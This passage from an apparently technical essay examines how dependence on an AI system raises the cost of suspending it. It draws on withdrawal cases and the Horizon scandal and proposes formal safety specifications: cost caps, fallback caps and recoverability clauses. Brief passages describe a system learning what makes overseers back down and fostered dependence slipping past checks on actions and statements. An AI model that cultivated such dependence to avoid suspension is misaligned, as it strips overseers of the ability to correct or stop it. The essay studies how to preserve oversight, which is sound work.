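The restriction was also relatively easy to enforce, because Anthropic could give the order itself and carry on with other tests in the meantime. No customers lost a service, so nobody outside the company had much reason to object. Suspending Claude's internet access for customers would be much harder, since many of them use it to search the web and operate websites.

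### Horizon: keeping a system known to be faulty

The history of the UK Post Office's Horizon software, which isn't AI, shows what can happen when no replacement is ready. The Post Office began using Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran, for its branches' accounts in 1999. The software sometimes showed money missing when it wasn't, and UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches in cases that involved its data.

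For most of this period, Horizon stayed in use mainly because the Post Office insisted that the software was reliable and fought the people who said otherwise. That is a problem of false or distorted beliefs rather than influence through circumstances, such as the difficulty of replacing the software.

In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office could no longer deny the faults and decided to build a replacement, but the project ran late and over budget. In November 2023 the Post Office agreed to pay Fujitsu another £36 million to keep Horizon running until March 2025, and it later extended the contract again. Its more than 11,000 branches couldn't open without software to take payments and keep accounts, and going back to paper was no longer realistic.

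Fraser had found the latest version of Horizon far more robust than the original, which was behind most of the convictions. The Post Office had also stopped bringing prosecutions based on Horizon, which removed the worst consequence of an error. But the system still had faults, and more than half of the sub-postmasters YouGov surveyed for the public inquiry in 2024 reported unexplained discrepancies. Each extension was defensible given the Post Office's position that year, but together the extensions kept a discredited system in use for more than five years after the ruling.

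### Why some exits succeeded

| Case | Fallback | Time to exit | Who bore the cost | Did the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Other AI models, once approved | About seven months | Users, contractors and Anthropic | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5, which some users disliked | Immediate | Users | No, it lasted less than a week for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Newer models, after six months side by side | Two weeks from the announcement | The few remaining users | Yes |
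| Live internet access in Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Tests without live internet | Immediate | Anthropic | Anthropic has announced no reversal |
| Horizon, after the 2019 ruling | None ready | More than five years, and still in use in 2025 | The Post Office and the people who ran its branches | The Post Office repeatedly put off replacing it |

Whether users had a fallback explains much of the difference between these outcomes. The Pentagon could bring other models into its classified systems while Claude was still running, and OpenAI's customers had six months to get used to newer models. The Post Office had no replacement system for its branches, so it couldn't leave Fujitsu even though it knew about the faults and wanted to.

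But GPT-5 was available on the day that OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and OpenAI still backed down, because ChatGPT subscribers who disliked the change could cancel. Pentagon staff also disliked the change imposed on them, but they risked their careers if they refused to comply. A power company's customers are somewhere in between. They may have no other supplier, but they can complain to politicians, and a blackout would give them a strong reason to do so.

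Five cases can't show how often dependence prevents a limit from being enforced, especially since the most dependent organisations may be missing. People notice when an organisation struggles to remove a system. If a board privately works out that suspending its system would cost 40 and decides not to try, there is no attempted withdrawal to study.

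## Representing dependence and its effect on specifiers in a world model

Even when nobody attempts a withdrawal, an engineer can estimate the enforcement cost and put it in a world model. For the grid, the model needs five quantities, updated once a month:

- $w$ is the share of the work that the system does, from 0 to 1.
- $F$ is the value of the fallback, in millions of euros a month.
- $C$ is the enforcement cost, here the cost of suspending the system.
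- $\ell$ is the limit in force, written as the largest expected harm the specifiers tolerate before they suspend the system.
- $d$ is the specifiers' decision when a fault exceeds the limit, either to enforce it or to relax it.

While the system runs, the company hands it a further share $a$ of the work each month, until it does everything:

$$w_{t+1} = \min(1,\; w_t + a)$$

The control-room staff forget while the system works and relearn while they do the work themselves. If both happen at 10 a year, then

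$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \tfrac{10}{12}\,(1 - 2w_t)$$

with $F$ kept between 0 and 100. The fallback loses 10/12 a month when the system does everything, and holds steady when the staff do half. Real forgetting and relearning are less regular, as the decay models showed.

The grid yields 110 on the system's share of the work and $F$ on the rest. Suspension leaves only $F$, so the loss is

$$C_t = w_t\,(110 - F_t)$$

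Suppose an engineer finds a fault with expected harm $h$. If $h$ is no greater than $\ell$, the specifiers have nothing to decide. Otherwise they either enforce the limit, which sets $w$ to 0, or relax it, which raises $\ell$ to $h$. The simplest rule for $d$, which the board has followed so far, is to enforce the limit when $h$ is greater than $C$.

In the run below, the system takes over all the work at once, the limit starts at 10, and engineers repair each fault before the next one appears.

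| Month | Fallback $F$ | Enforcement cost $C$ | Harm from fault $h$ | Decision $d$ | Limit afterwards $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | No fault | None | 10 |
| 12 | 90 | 20 | 15 | Relax | 15 |
| 24 | 80 | 30 | 12 | None needed | 15 |
| 36 | 70 | 40 | 25 | Relax | 25 |

In the first week, the board would have suspended the system over any of these three faults. By month 24, a fault that exceeds the original limit doesn't require a decision, because the board has already raised the limit above that level.

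The enforcement cost also depends on the speed of the handover. If the company hands over a twelfth of the grid each month, the staff stay in practice for the first half-year, and the enforcement cost passes 25 in month 28 instead of month 19.

Engineers could build $w$, $F$ and $C$ into a world model without much controversy, but they would have more trouble with $\ell$ and $d$, which describe the people who are supposed to be in charge of the model.

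### A fixed specification

The simplest choice is to leave the specifiers out of the world model. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification is a separate function that scores each system between 0 and 1 relative to a world model, and nothing that happens inside the world model can change that function.

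Suppose the specification covers only the load on each power line. Two systems route power identically, so they get the same score, but the first gives the control-room staff regular drills and the second leaves them idle. After three years, suspending the first would cost 10 and suspending the second would cost 40, and no calculation within the model would reveal the difference.

The safety plan also assumes that someone will disable the system if monitoring reveals an error, but a model with a fixed specification can't represent a board that finds disabling it too expensive.

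A design that checks for a usable backup does somewhat better. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a setup where an advanced controller runs the plant while a verifier checks that a simpler controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier only needs to check about two steps ahead. If the simpler controller were the old control room, the check would eventually fail, but only once the staff could no longer make the grid safe. Suspending the advanced controller might have become too expensive long before then.

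### Predicting what the specifiers will do

Engineers who want the model to include this pressure could add a forecast of the specifiers' decision. Some researchers think world models need this kind of component for other reasons. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a robot working around people needs to model their intentions, because they change their behaviour in response to its movements. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model used to veto harmful actions must cover people's social and mental worlds, since AI can do as much unforeseen damage there as in the physical world.

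For the board, a forecast might look like this:

$$\Pr(\text{relax}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C + b - h)/\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how error-prone the board is, as in the off-switch game, and $b$ stands for everything else that affects its choice. An approaching election might make $b$ positive, and fear of prosecution might make it negative. In month 36, with $C$ = 40 and $h$ = 25, a board with $\beta$ = 10 and $b$ = 0 relaxes the limit 82% of the time. If fear of prosecution makes $b$ = −20, it does so 38% of the time.

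Nobody has measured $b$ or $\beta$ for any board, and the recorded withdrawals don't suggest a simple pattern. OpenAI gave in to its customers even though it had a replacement ready, while the Pentagon went ahead with its withdrawal despite the disruption.

A neural network trained on many such decisions might predict them better, but it would be hard to use in a proof. Worden compares neural networks to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 answers are right. Worden therefore wants world models built from conventional software or symbolic AI, which people can reason about. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

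A good forecast would also create problems. A board that learned it was 82% likely to give in might change its mind, which would make the forecast wrong. And a system trained against an accurate model of the board could learn which circumstances make the board back down.

### Leaving the decision open

The engineers could instead track only $w$, $F$ and $C$, and let the specifiers do anything at any time. They would need to know how many people could still run the grid by hand and how well, which a drill can help to answer, but they wouldn't need a theory of the board's psychology or politics. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow combining a rigorous model of the engineering with a looser one of the social surroundings.

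This model still supports useful proofs. Whatever the specifiers decide, the fallback can't lose more than 10/12 in a month, and the system can't do more than all of the work. So after $t$ months,

$$C_t \;\le\; 10 + \tfrac{10}{12}\,t$$

Before deployment, the board could work out from this that suspending the system over a harm of 25 will be worthwhile for at least the first 18 months.

The model still relies on a psychological assumption, that a higher cost makes people less willing to enforce a limit. Without it, there would be little reason to track the cost. The assumption covers only the direction of the effect, so nobody has to estimate its size, and a board can still enforce a limit when the cost is high or abandon one when the cost is low. The engineers also have to decide whose losses $C$ includes, since a suspension can harm the company's customers while protecting their neighbours.

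### Checking every possible decision

Dalrymple and colleagues would leave the decision open through nondeterminism, as with the town's demand for water. If $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, $\pi$ is the system, $m_b$ is the world model in which people behave as in $b$, and $\psi$ is the specification's score, the verifier has to show that

$$\psi(\pi, m_b) = 1 \quad \text{for every } b \in B$$

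The method works only if the specification is about something the system can affect regardless of what people do. Suppose the specification is that the specifiers never relax the limit. The specifiers may do anything, so $B$ includes a board that relaxes the limit in the first month for no reason. Every system therefore fails the specification, including one that keeps the control room in perfect order and one that does nothing.

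In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical assurance, Ammann suggests specifications for harmful outcomes that compare each system with a world in which it does nothing. If the world model allows people to do anything, the highest possible probability that they relax the limit is 1 both with and without the system. The difference between these worst cases is always 0, so every system passes.

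The engineers could also remove unprovoked relaxations from $B$, for instance by assuming that the board relaxes the limit only when $C > h$. The model would then depend on a theory of the board's behaviour again, and that theory would not cover a board that relaxed the limit out of laziness.

A specification about cost avoids these problems. Suppose it requires that $C$ never exceed 20. A system that takes over all the work at once violates this requirement in month 13 if the board leaves the system running. A system that never accepts more than half of the work keeps $F$ at 100 and $C$ at 5 or less, whatever the board decides about the limit. The verifier can therefore tell the two systems apart.

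But the engineers can't allow for every possibility. If $B$ includes a board that dismisses the whole control room, $F$ drops to 0, and even a system that does half the work has an enforcement cost of 55. Almost no useful system would pass, so the proof has to assume that the company keeps its staff. This is another assumption about people, but a regulator can check it against the payroll much more easily than they could check a theory of how directors decide.

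### Hazard analysis without numbers

Safety engineers can include the specifiers without writing equations. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett and colleagues use a method that treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and how they get feedback. The analyst then asks how each control action could go wrong. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.

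For the grid, the loss is a regional blackout, the hazard is running the grid under a system with a serious known fault, and the control action is suspending that system. In month 36 the board doesn't suspend it. The analyst then looks for a cause in the catalogue by Barrett and colleagues, which includes unwillingness to act because of dependency. The board's choice therefore counts as a failure of control, even though the software, the sensors and the off switch all work as designed.

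Their catalogue also includes a cause that the cost-tracking model would not capture. People may relax a limit after a period without accidents, even if that was only luck. The grid's board might do this in the first year, while suspension would still cause little disruption.

Barrett and colleagues also warn that control can weaken for years before anything triggers a failure. They recommend regular audits and a review whenever the organisation changes something. The power company could treat an experienced operator's retirement as such a change and check how it affects the fallback before deciding not to hire a replacement.

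The method can't show how much dependence is too much. It would flag the same possible cause in month 12 and month 36, even though the enforcement cost doubles in between. Barrett and colleagues call their catalogue preliminary, and they mostly leave out the managers and regulators above the person who operates the controls. In the grid example, those managers and regulators are the specifiers. Still, the method helps in choosing which quantities to put in a world model, because it might lead an engineer to ask about the control room.

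### Three years of possible errors

Any guarantee about dependence must hold for years, so the world model has a long time to go wrong. With a 1% chance of error each month, the error formula from the water tank example gives a lower bound of $0.99^{36}$, or about 0.70, after 36 months.

| Months | Floor of the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.89 |
| 36 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.55 |

To keep the floor at 0.95 for three years, the engineers would have to reduce the monthly chance of error to about 0.14%. The actual probability that a system meets its specification may be higher than the floor, because the system may meet it even when the model is wrong. The formula assumes that, as long as the model has been right so far, the risk of a new error each month is at most 1%. If 1% is only the overall chance for each month, the floor after three years is $1 - 36 \times 0.01$, or 0.64.

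The most likely errors about dependence may be persistent ones rather than monthly accidents. If the staff lose 20 a year instead of 10, the model is wrong from the first day, and suspension in month 36 costs 70 instead of 40. A single bad measurement can also have lasting effects. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) finds that errors in observation or memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. If an easy drill overstates $F$ by 10, every later estimate could start from the wrong value.

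Engineers can respond by making the model less precise. Ammann's reply to critics explains that a model can be reliable without being exact, as when it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For the control room, the model might assume a loss of between 5 and 20 a year, so that suspension in month 36 would cost between 25 and 70. This range is more likely to contain the true cost, but the board can count on only 9 months, instead of 18, in which suspension costs no more than 25.

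Another response is to have each guarantee cover a shorter period. Ammann argues that even short guarantees could be very useful. A guarantee renewed every month would have a floor of 0.99 each time. But a system that fails a renewal has to stop, and stopping the grid's system in month 36 would cost 40. The board would then have a strong reason to approve a weaker specification so that the system could pass.

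### Whether anyone can model social effects

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing, and by one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk in past Mars missions. Dickson expects the gap between proof and world to be wider for the most serious threats from AI, because these involve people. The developers of a chatbot can't know who will eventually read its answers, so they wouldn't know whose minds to model. They also couldn't get the data to do so, since a multi-year project had mapped only a millionth of a human brain.

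Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology and says some of the proposed proofs would require roughly a thousand years of progress.

Defenders say these critics demand too much. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero and that a specification can include probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. These are good replies to the argument about brains in the case of the control room, because an engineer can find out whether the staff can still run the grid by watching them try.

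Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible, but this doesn't work for dependence. People can come to depend on a simple controller that has no plan and no model of them, so the danger of dependence isn't evidence that anyone could model it.

The two sides disagree less about human decisions than they seem to. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless averaging over many people makes the result predictable. She considers electrical grids a good fit. The example used here involves both kinds of problem. Physics governs the power lines, but a handful of directors decide whether to suspend the system, too few for their differences to average out.

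In the discussion under Ammann's reply, one critic asked how anyone could put a reliable bound on human psychology. Another commenter suggested limiting how much information a system may send to people, arguing that nobody can be manipulated by a few bits. This might help against persuasion, but it would not stop a system from influencing people by changing their circumstances. For example, a system could leave the control room idle for three years without sending the board any messages.

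Some later work makes narrower claims. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers proofs about what an AI agent can do through its connections to the outside world, and deliberately leaves out whether its words deceive or manipulate. Dependence could escape checks on both actions and words, since each action may be permitted and each statement true. Ammann's programme plan separates the proof tools from the question of whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing human influence, which it leaves to social scientists.

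The same programme might have provided a practical test, but its funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the rapid progress of AI as the reason, so the decision isn't evidence that the modelling had failed. But a full demonstration on something like a power grid may now take longer.

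Proofs have become much easier to produce. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that AI suits this work because a small, trusted program checks every step, so an AI system that writes nonsense has to try again. In 2026, AI agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that the original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

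Easier proofs would help the grid's engineers test many versions of their model, with different rates of decay and assumptions about staffing. An AI assistant might also point out that they had forgotten to include the control room. But the proof that $C$ stays below $10 + \frac{10}{12}t$ was already easy and takes only two lines. A computer can confirm that the bound follows if the staff lose no more than 10 a year, but the company can find out whether that assumption is true only by having the staff run the grid. As Ammann's plan acknowledges, when proofs become easier, more of the trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

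## Writing a limit on dependence as a safety specification

Once a world model includes the fallback and the enforcement cost, engineers can write a safety specification that limits dependence. The specification could cap the whole enforcement cost, cap only the fallback loss, or require that people always be able to restore the fallback. A system can fully meet any of these requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this property because a system that has met its specification gains nothing by going further. An instruction to keep dependence as low as possible lacks this property, and the surest way to follow that instruction is to do no useful work.

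### A cap on the enforcement cost

In words, the cost cap is that, with a probability of at least 99%, suspending the system never costs more than 20 during its first three years. In symbols, with one step per month:

$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,G^{\le 36}\,(C \le 20)\,]$$

The $G$ means "at every step", and the 36 limits the requirement to 36 months. The notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as a language for safety specifications. Software such as PRISM can check these formulas. PRISM's manual, *Property Specification*, includes an example of the same form, in which a quantity must stay below 10 with probability at least 0.99.

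A program can do the check by working backwards from the end of the three years. It computes $p_k$, the probability that the cost stays within the cap for $k$ more months. If the cost is already above 20, $p_k$ is 0. If it is within the cap and no months remain, $p_k$ is 1. Otherwise, $p_k$ is the average of $p_{k-1}$ over the states the grid might be in a month later. Where the model doesn't specify a choice, such as how much work the company hands over, the program uses the choice that gives the lowest probability, so the guarantee holds for every choice.

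The original grid system fails in month 13, when its enforcement cost of $10 + 10t$ after $t$ years first exceeds 20. That model is deterministic, so the 99% threshold makes no difference. The threshold would matter for a company that kept its staff in practice but faced a 2% chance each year that several experienced operators would leave together, raising the cost from 10 to 25. The probability of avoiding this for three years is $0.98^3$, or about 94%, so the system would fail at a 99% threshold but pass at 90%.

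The cap also excludes a system that harms nobody. If a system yields 130 while the control room stays at 100, its enforcement cost is 30, so it fails on day one purely because it is so useful. A supplier could also meet the cap by providing a worse service. In year three, when the control room is worth 70, a supplier that cut its system's yield from 110 to 90 would reduce the enforcement cost to 20. The system would pass, although the region would be worse off than if the company had never deployed it.

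### A cap on the fallback loss

The fallback cap ignores how good the system is and limits only the decline of the alternative:

$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,G^{\le 36}\,(100 - F \le 10)\,]$$

Here 100 is what the control room would be worth if the company had never deployed the system. The same software can check this formula the same way. The table compares the two caps when the system has a suspected fault whose expected harm is 25.

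| Case | Enforcement cost | Fallback loss | Yield if the faulty system runs | Yield if the board suspends it | Cost cap of 20 | Fallback cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, first week | 10 | 0 | 85 | 100 | Pass | Pass |
| System worth 130, sound control room | 30 | 0 | 105 | 100 | Fail | Pass |
| Original system, year three | 40 | 30 | 85 | 70 | Fail | Fail |
| Year three, yield cut to 90 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 70 | Pass | Fail |

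The system worth 130 fails the cost cap, although the region would be better off than before deployment even if that system ran with the fault. The system passes the fallback cap. Both year-three cases fail the fallback cap, and in both the region is worse off than before deployment whatever the board does.

It also puts a floor under how badly things can turn out. If the system yields $B$ and a fault does harm $h$, a board that picks the better option gets

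$$\max(B - h,\; F) \;\ge\; F$$

With a cap of 10, $F$ is at least 90, so the region never gets less than 90, no matter how bad the fault is. This assumes the board notices the fault in time and judges it correctly.

The floor protects only the people whose yield it includes. If most of the harm fell on a neighbouring region, the fallback cap would not protect the people there.

PRISM can check averages as easily as probabilities, so engineers should also be careful not to cap the average loss by mistake. A system with a one-in-ten chance of eliminating the control room, and otherwise no effect on it, has an average fallback loss of 10. It would meet a cap on the average but fail the formula above.

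Finally, somebody has to measure $F$ on the grid as it is now, not as it was when the staff last ran it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in measure can track the real quantity well until someone makes it a target. If the specification relied on scores from one standard drill, the staff could become very good at that drill while forgetting the rest of the job.

### A right to restore the fallback

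Both caps treat a loss of 10 the same whether people could recover it in a month or never. A *recoverability* clause addresses this by requiring that, at every moment, people have a strategy that would restore the control room within a set time and budget, whatever the system does.

Most logics for checking software describe what will happen or what might happen. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) points out that when a system includes both people and AI components, it usually matters who can control what happens. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced an operator for this. Writing $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle$ before a goal means that the players in group $A$ have a strategy that achieves the goal no matter what everyone else does.

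One of the paper's examples is a set of processors that share a memory. An older logic can express that a processor could always reach the memory if all the others cooperated. With the new operator, an engineer can require that the processor can reach it even if the others don't cooperate. The grid needs this stronger requirement because a supplier or an AI system might not help the company stop depending on it.

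Later work added limits on resources. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, write $\langle\langle A^b \rangle\rangle$ when the strategy must use no more than $b$. Resource use has to stay within this limit at every step, so a plan can't exceed it at first and make up the difference by producing resources later. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, also allow for chance. In their logic, an engineer can write that a group can succeed with a probability above 0.9 while using at most 100 units of some resource.

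Combining these ideas gives a formula for the grid:

$$G\;\langle\langle \text{people} \rangle\rangle\; P_{\ge 0.95}\,\big[\,\Diamond^{\,\text{time}\,\le\,12}_{\,\text{loss}\,\le\,200}\;(F = 100)\,\big]$$

The $\Diamond$ means "eventually". At every step, people must be able to get the control room back to 100 within 12 months with at least 95% probability, losing at most 200 in output compared with leaving the system on.

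### Checking recoverability on the grid

A program can find the states that satisfy the inner part of the formula by starting at the goal and working outwards. It first lists a control room worth 100, which needs no restoring. It then adds one that has lost a month of practice and is worth about 99.2, because the staff can bring it back to 100 by running the grid for a month. After twelve rounds, the list extends down to 90. The clause therefore holds as long as the control room is worth at least 90, and the original system breaks it in month 13.

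The best strategy in this model is to suspend the system completely. Handing back three quarters of the work would take twice as long and lose more in total, because the staff would relearn at only half the speed. If the control room has been idle for $n$ months, restoring it also takes $n$ months, and the output lost is

$$10n + \tfrac{5}{12}\,n(n+1)$$

After one year of disuse, this comes to 185, which is within the budget. After two years it is 490, and after three it is 915. The total grows faster than the period of disuse because longer disuse leaves the control room both weaker and slower to repair.

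So far, the clause has the same effect as a fallback cap of 10, but their effects differ when the speed of relearning changes. If the supplier kept the operating records to itself, the staff might relearn at 5 a year instead of 10. Because the clause requires a strategy that works without the supplier's help, it would then allow the control room to lose no more than 5.

Conversely, a neighbouring company might lend enough trained operators to restore a loss of 20 in six months, during which about 130 of output would be lost. The grid would then meet the recoverability clause even with a control room worth only 80. Suspending the system would reduce output by 30 at first, so a board that considered only the current month would not suspend it over a fault of 25, but a board that looked six months ahead would. Recoverability therefore depends on more foresight than the fallback cap does, and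 a cautious specification would include both.

The control room also has to stay restored. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) gives proofs that a machine, such as an autonomous vehicle, will move to a safer state within a fixed period after its risk gets too high. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) requires a system to recover within time $\alpha$ and then stay recovered for at least time $\beta$. Without the second requirement, a company could meet the clause by hiring contractors for one day. If a safe replacement for the AI system takes seven months to install, $\beta$ should be at least seven months.

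People must also be able to follow the strategy, but the standard logic would accept a restoration plan with ten thousand branches. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) instead limits strategies to short lists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and measures a strategy's complexity by the number of symbols in its conditions. It also gives each player a budget that can't be refilled. A plan for the grid could be as short as "if the control room is worth less than 100, let the staff run everything; otherwise, use the AI system".

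Computing power isn't the main obstacle for a model this small. A program that tracks the control room month by month, recording whether the system is on, the months used and the money spent, has about 630,000 states to consider. Chen, Forejt and colleagues checked a seven-player model of a small local power grid with 6.2 million states in about 18 minutes on a PC. They found that its users had a strong incentive to depart from the scheme meant to spread out demand. Checking gets much harder when people can produce several resources as well as use them up, but a restoration plan only uses up time and money.

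### Staying inside a safe region

Control engineers use a related concept, invariance, for regions that a system should never leave. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) defines a region as *controlled invariant* if, from every point inside it, some choice of control keeps the system inside. The region is *forward invariant* under a given controller if that controller keeps the system inside. For the water tank, the region between 2 and 8 metres is both.

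For the grid, the region where the control room is worth at least 90 is controlled invariant, because the company can always stop the decline by giving half of the work back to the staff. The region isn't forward invariant if the system does all the work. Controlled invariance means that people can avoid losing the fallback, and recoverability means that they can get it back.

Engineers can turn this into a rule for the system itself. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a method that uses a function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and limits how fast $h$ may fall as it approaches zero. For the grid, let $h = F - 90$, and require that $h$ never fall faster per year than its own current value. Since $F$ changes by $10(1 - 2w)$ a year, the rule is

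$$10(1 - 2w) \ge -(F - 90) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{F - 90}{20}$$

The system may do all of the work when the control room is worth 100, three quarters of it at 95, and half at 90. The control room's value approaches 90 but never falls below it. Nobody has to make a drastic decision on a particular day, because the system hands work back gradually.

### Abortable plans

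In *Abortable plans* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar requirement for an AI system's plans. A plan is abortable if the part already carried out, together with the steps for aborting it, has very little effect on the world. In his example, an AI that has to paint a car pink builds tiny self-copying machines to do it. A shutdown button stops the AI but may leave the machines working. An abort button also makes the machines quietly destroy themselves, which the AI has built them to be able to do at any time.

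By this standard, the grid's off switch is only a shutdown button. Pressing it stops the software but doesn't bring back the operators' skills. Recoverability is weaker than abortability because it allows a year of disruption and leaves the work of recovery to people. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants the AI to have arranged things so that little further action is necessary.

The comparison shows why the timing of a system's preparations for being stopped matters. Self-copying machines can destroy themselves in moments if their designer planned for it. No plan can restore an operator's skill that quickly, so the grid system could make its work abortable only by keeping the operators in practice from the start.

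### Why the clause has to bind early

The cap on the fallback loss is useful only if it takes effect while the specifiers would still enforce their other limits. With a forgone benefit of 10 and a harm of 25, the board stops being willing once the fallback loss reaches 15, after 1.5 years, so the cap must lie below 15. More generally, for a system that yields $B$ and a harm $h$,

$$\text{cap} \;<\; h - (B - 100)$$

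A cap of 20 would take effect after two years, six months after the board had become unwilling to act on such a fault. A cap of 10 would take effect after one year, six months before that point. The company could use those six months to recruit staff, or to find out that its measurements of the control room were too optimistic.

The right cap also depends on which harms the specifiers want to be able to act on. To keep the board willing to suspend the system over a harm of 15, they would have to set the cap below 5, a level the original system reaches in six months.

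The required cap also changes when the system improves. If an upgrade raised the yield from 110 to 118, the cap for a harm of 25 would have to fall below 7. For the system worth 130, no cap would be low enough, because suspending it loses 30 even with a perfect control room. The floor still holds, so the region loses nothing compared with never deploying the system, but the specifiers can't count on being willing to enforce the limit.

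### When the specifiers relax the clause

The people who might drop a safety limit because it has become too disruptive to enforce can also drop or weaken the clause limiting dependence. If the board raises the fallback cap from 10 to 30, the verifier will correctly prove that the system meets the new cap for three years.

The recoverability clause has the same weakness, because it requires only that people be able to restore the control room. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga note in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (2007) that players in the standard logic can revoke their strategies, so a group that has a winning strategy today may abandon it tomorrow. A board could therefore meet the clause every month for years without restoring the control room.

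The clause is also hard to defend when it first takes effect, because there may be no fault. In month 12, the board would have to give half of the work back to the staff to stop the decline. This would cost 10 a month, half of the enforcement cost of 20 and equal to the whole benefit of having the system, to guard against a danger that nobody has seen. Cheaper ways to maintain staff skills would make the clause easier to accept. But as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, any costly safety measure gives people an incentive to disregard it.

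An early trigger answers part of this objection. Stopping the decline costs 10 a month in year one and 20 in year three, so the board faces less pressure if it decides early. Suspending the system also remains a workable option if a fault with a harm of 25 appears. The clause makes the board decide openly, on a particular date, whether to give up the control room. Without it, the control room could be lost through a series of retirements that nobody discussed.

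But the trigger helps much less if the board gives in the first time. If the board raises the cap by 10 every year, the control room will be worth 70 in year three, just as it would be without a clause. Returning to a sound control room would mean losing 185 in output after the first year and 915 after the third, so each postponement makes the next more tempting.

If the board is likely to give in, the engineers can exclude it from the "people" in the formula and require that a regulator be able to restore the control room whatever the system and the board do. This clause is stricter because the regulator would need the power to keep staff whom the board wanted to dismiss. It helps only if the regulator is under less pressure than the board.

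Another option is to build the gradual handover into the system, so that work returns to the staff automatically unless somebody changes the software. Relaxing the clause would then take a deliberate act instead of neglect. But making the handover impossible to change would be risky. In a severe storm, handing half the grid to operators who are out of practice might cause the blackout the specifiers were trying to prevent. The specifiers also need to be able to correct a cap that turns out to be wrong.

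A compromise would let the board raise the cap only while the fallback loss is below 5. In the grid example, it could do so in the first six months or after restoring the control room, when suspending the system would cost less than 15. The board would then always decide while it could still easily do without the system. Somebody could repeal this rule too, but that would be harder if only people who didn't get their electricity from the same grid could repeal it.

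## Telling fostered dependence from ordinary usefulness

The caps and the recoverability clause apply to the condition of the control room, whatever the cause. Suppose a neighbouring company hires away a third of the operators, which leaves the control room worth 70. The grid would then fail a fallback cap of 10, even if its AI system had never done more than half of the work. The board needs that result, because suspension would now cause a greater loss, whoever is to blame. But the supplier did nothing wrong, and a cap that both careful and careless designs fail gives suppliers no reason to be careful.

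The opposite mistake is also possible. A system that leaves the operators idle might pass the cap only because the company pays for enough drills to keep the control room at 95.

To judge the system's behavior, engineers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently or never been deployed.

### A bound on the difference

Write $L(\pi, b)$ for the fallback loss after three years when the system follows policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, and people respond in manner $b$. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline policy and $B$ the set of ways people might respond. With an illustrative bound of 15, the property is

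$$L(\pi, b) - L(\pi_0, b) \;\le\; 15 \quad \text{for every } b \in B$$

Each $b$ is a rule for how people react, so the same $b$ can lead them to act differently under different systems. For example, if the rule is to dismiss any operator who has had no work for a year, people will dismiss operators only under a system that leaves operators idle for that long.

If $B$ includes a board that dismisses everyone regardless, comparing worst cases would again give a difference of 0 for every system. When we use the same $b$ on both sides, that board adds nothing to the difference, and the other ways of responding still count.

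This property relates two courses of events, so an inspector can't check it from a single record, as they could check whether a water tank stayed between 2 and 8 metres. Computer scientists call this kind of property a *hyperproperty*, and Dalrymple and colleagues expressly allow hyperproperties and causal counterfactual queries in safety specifications.

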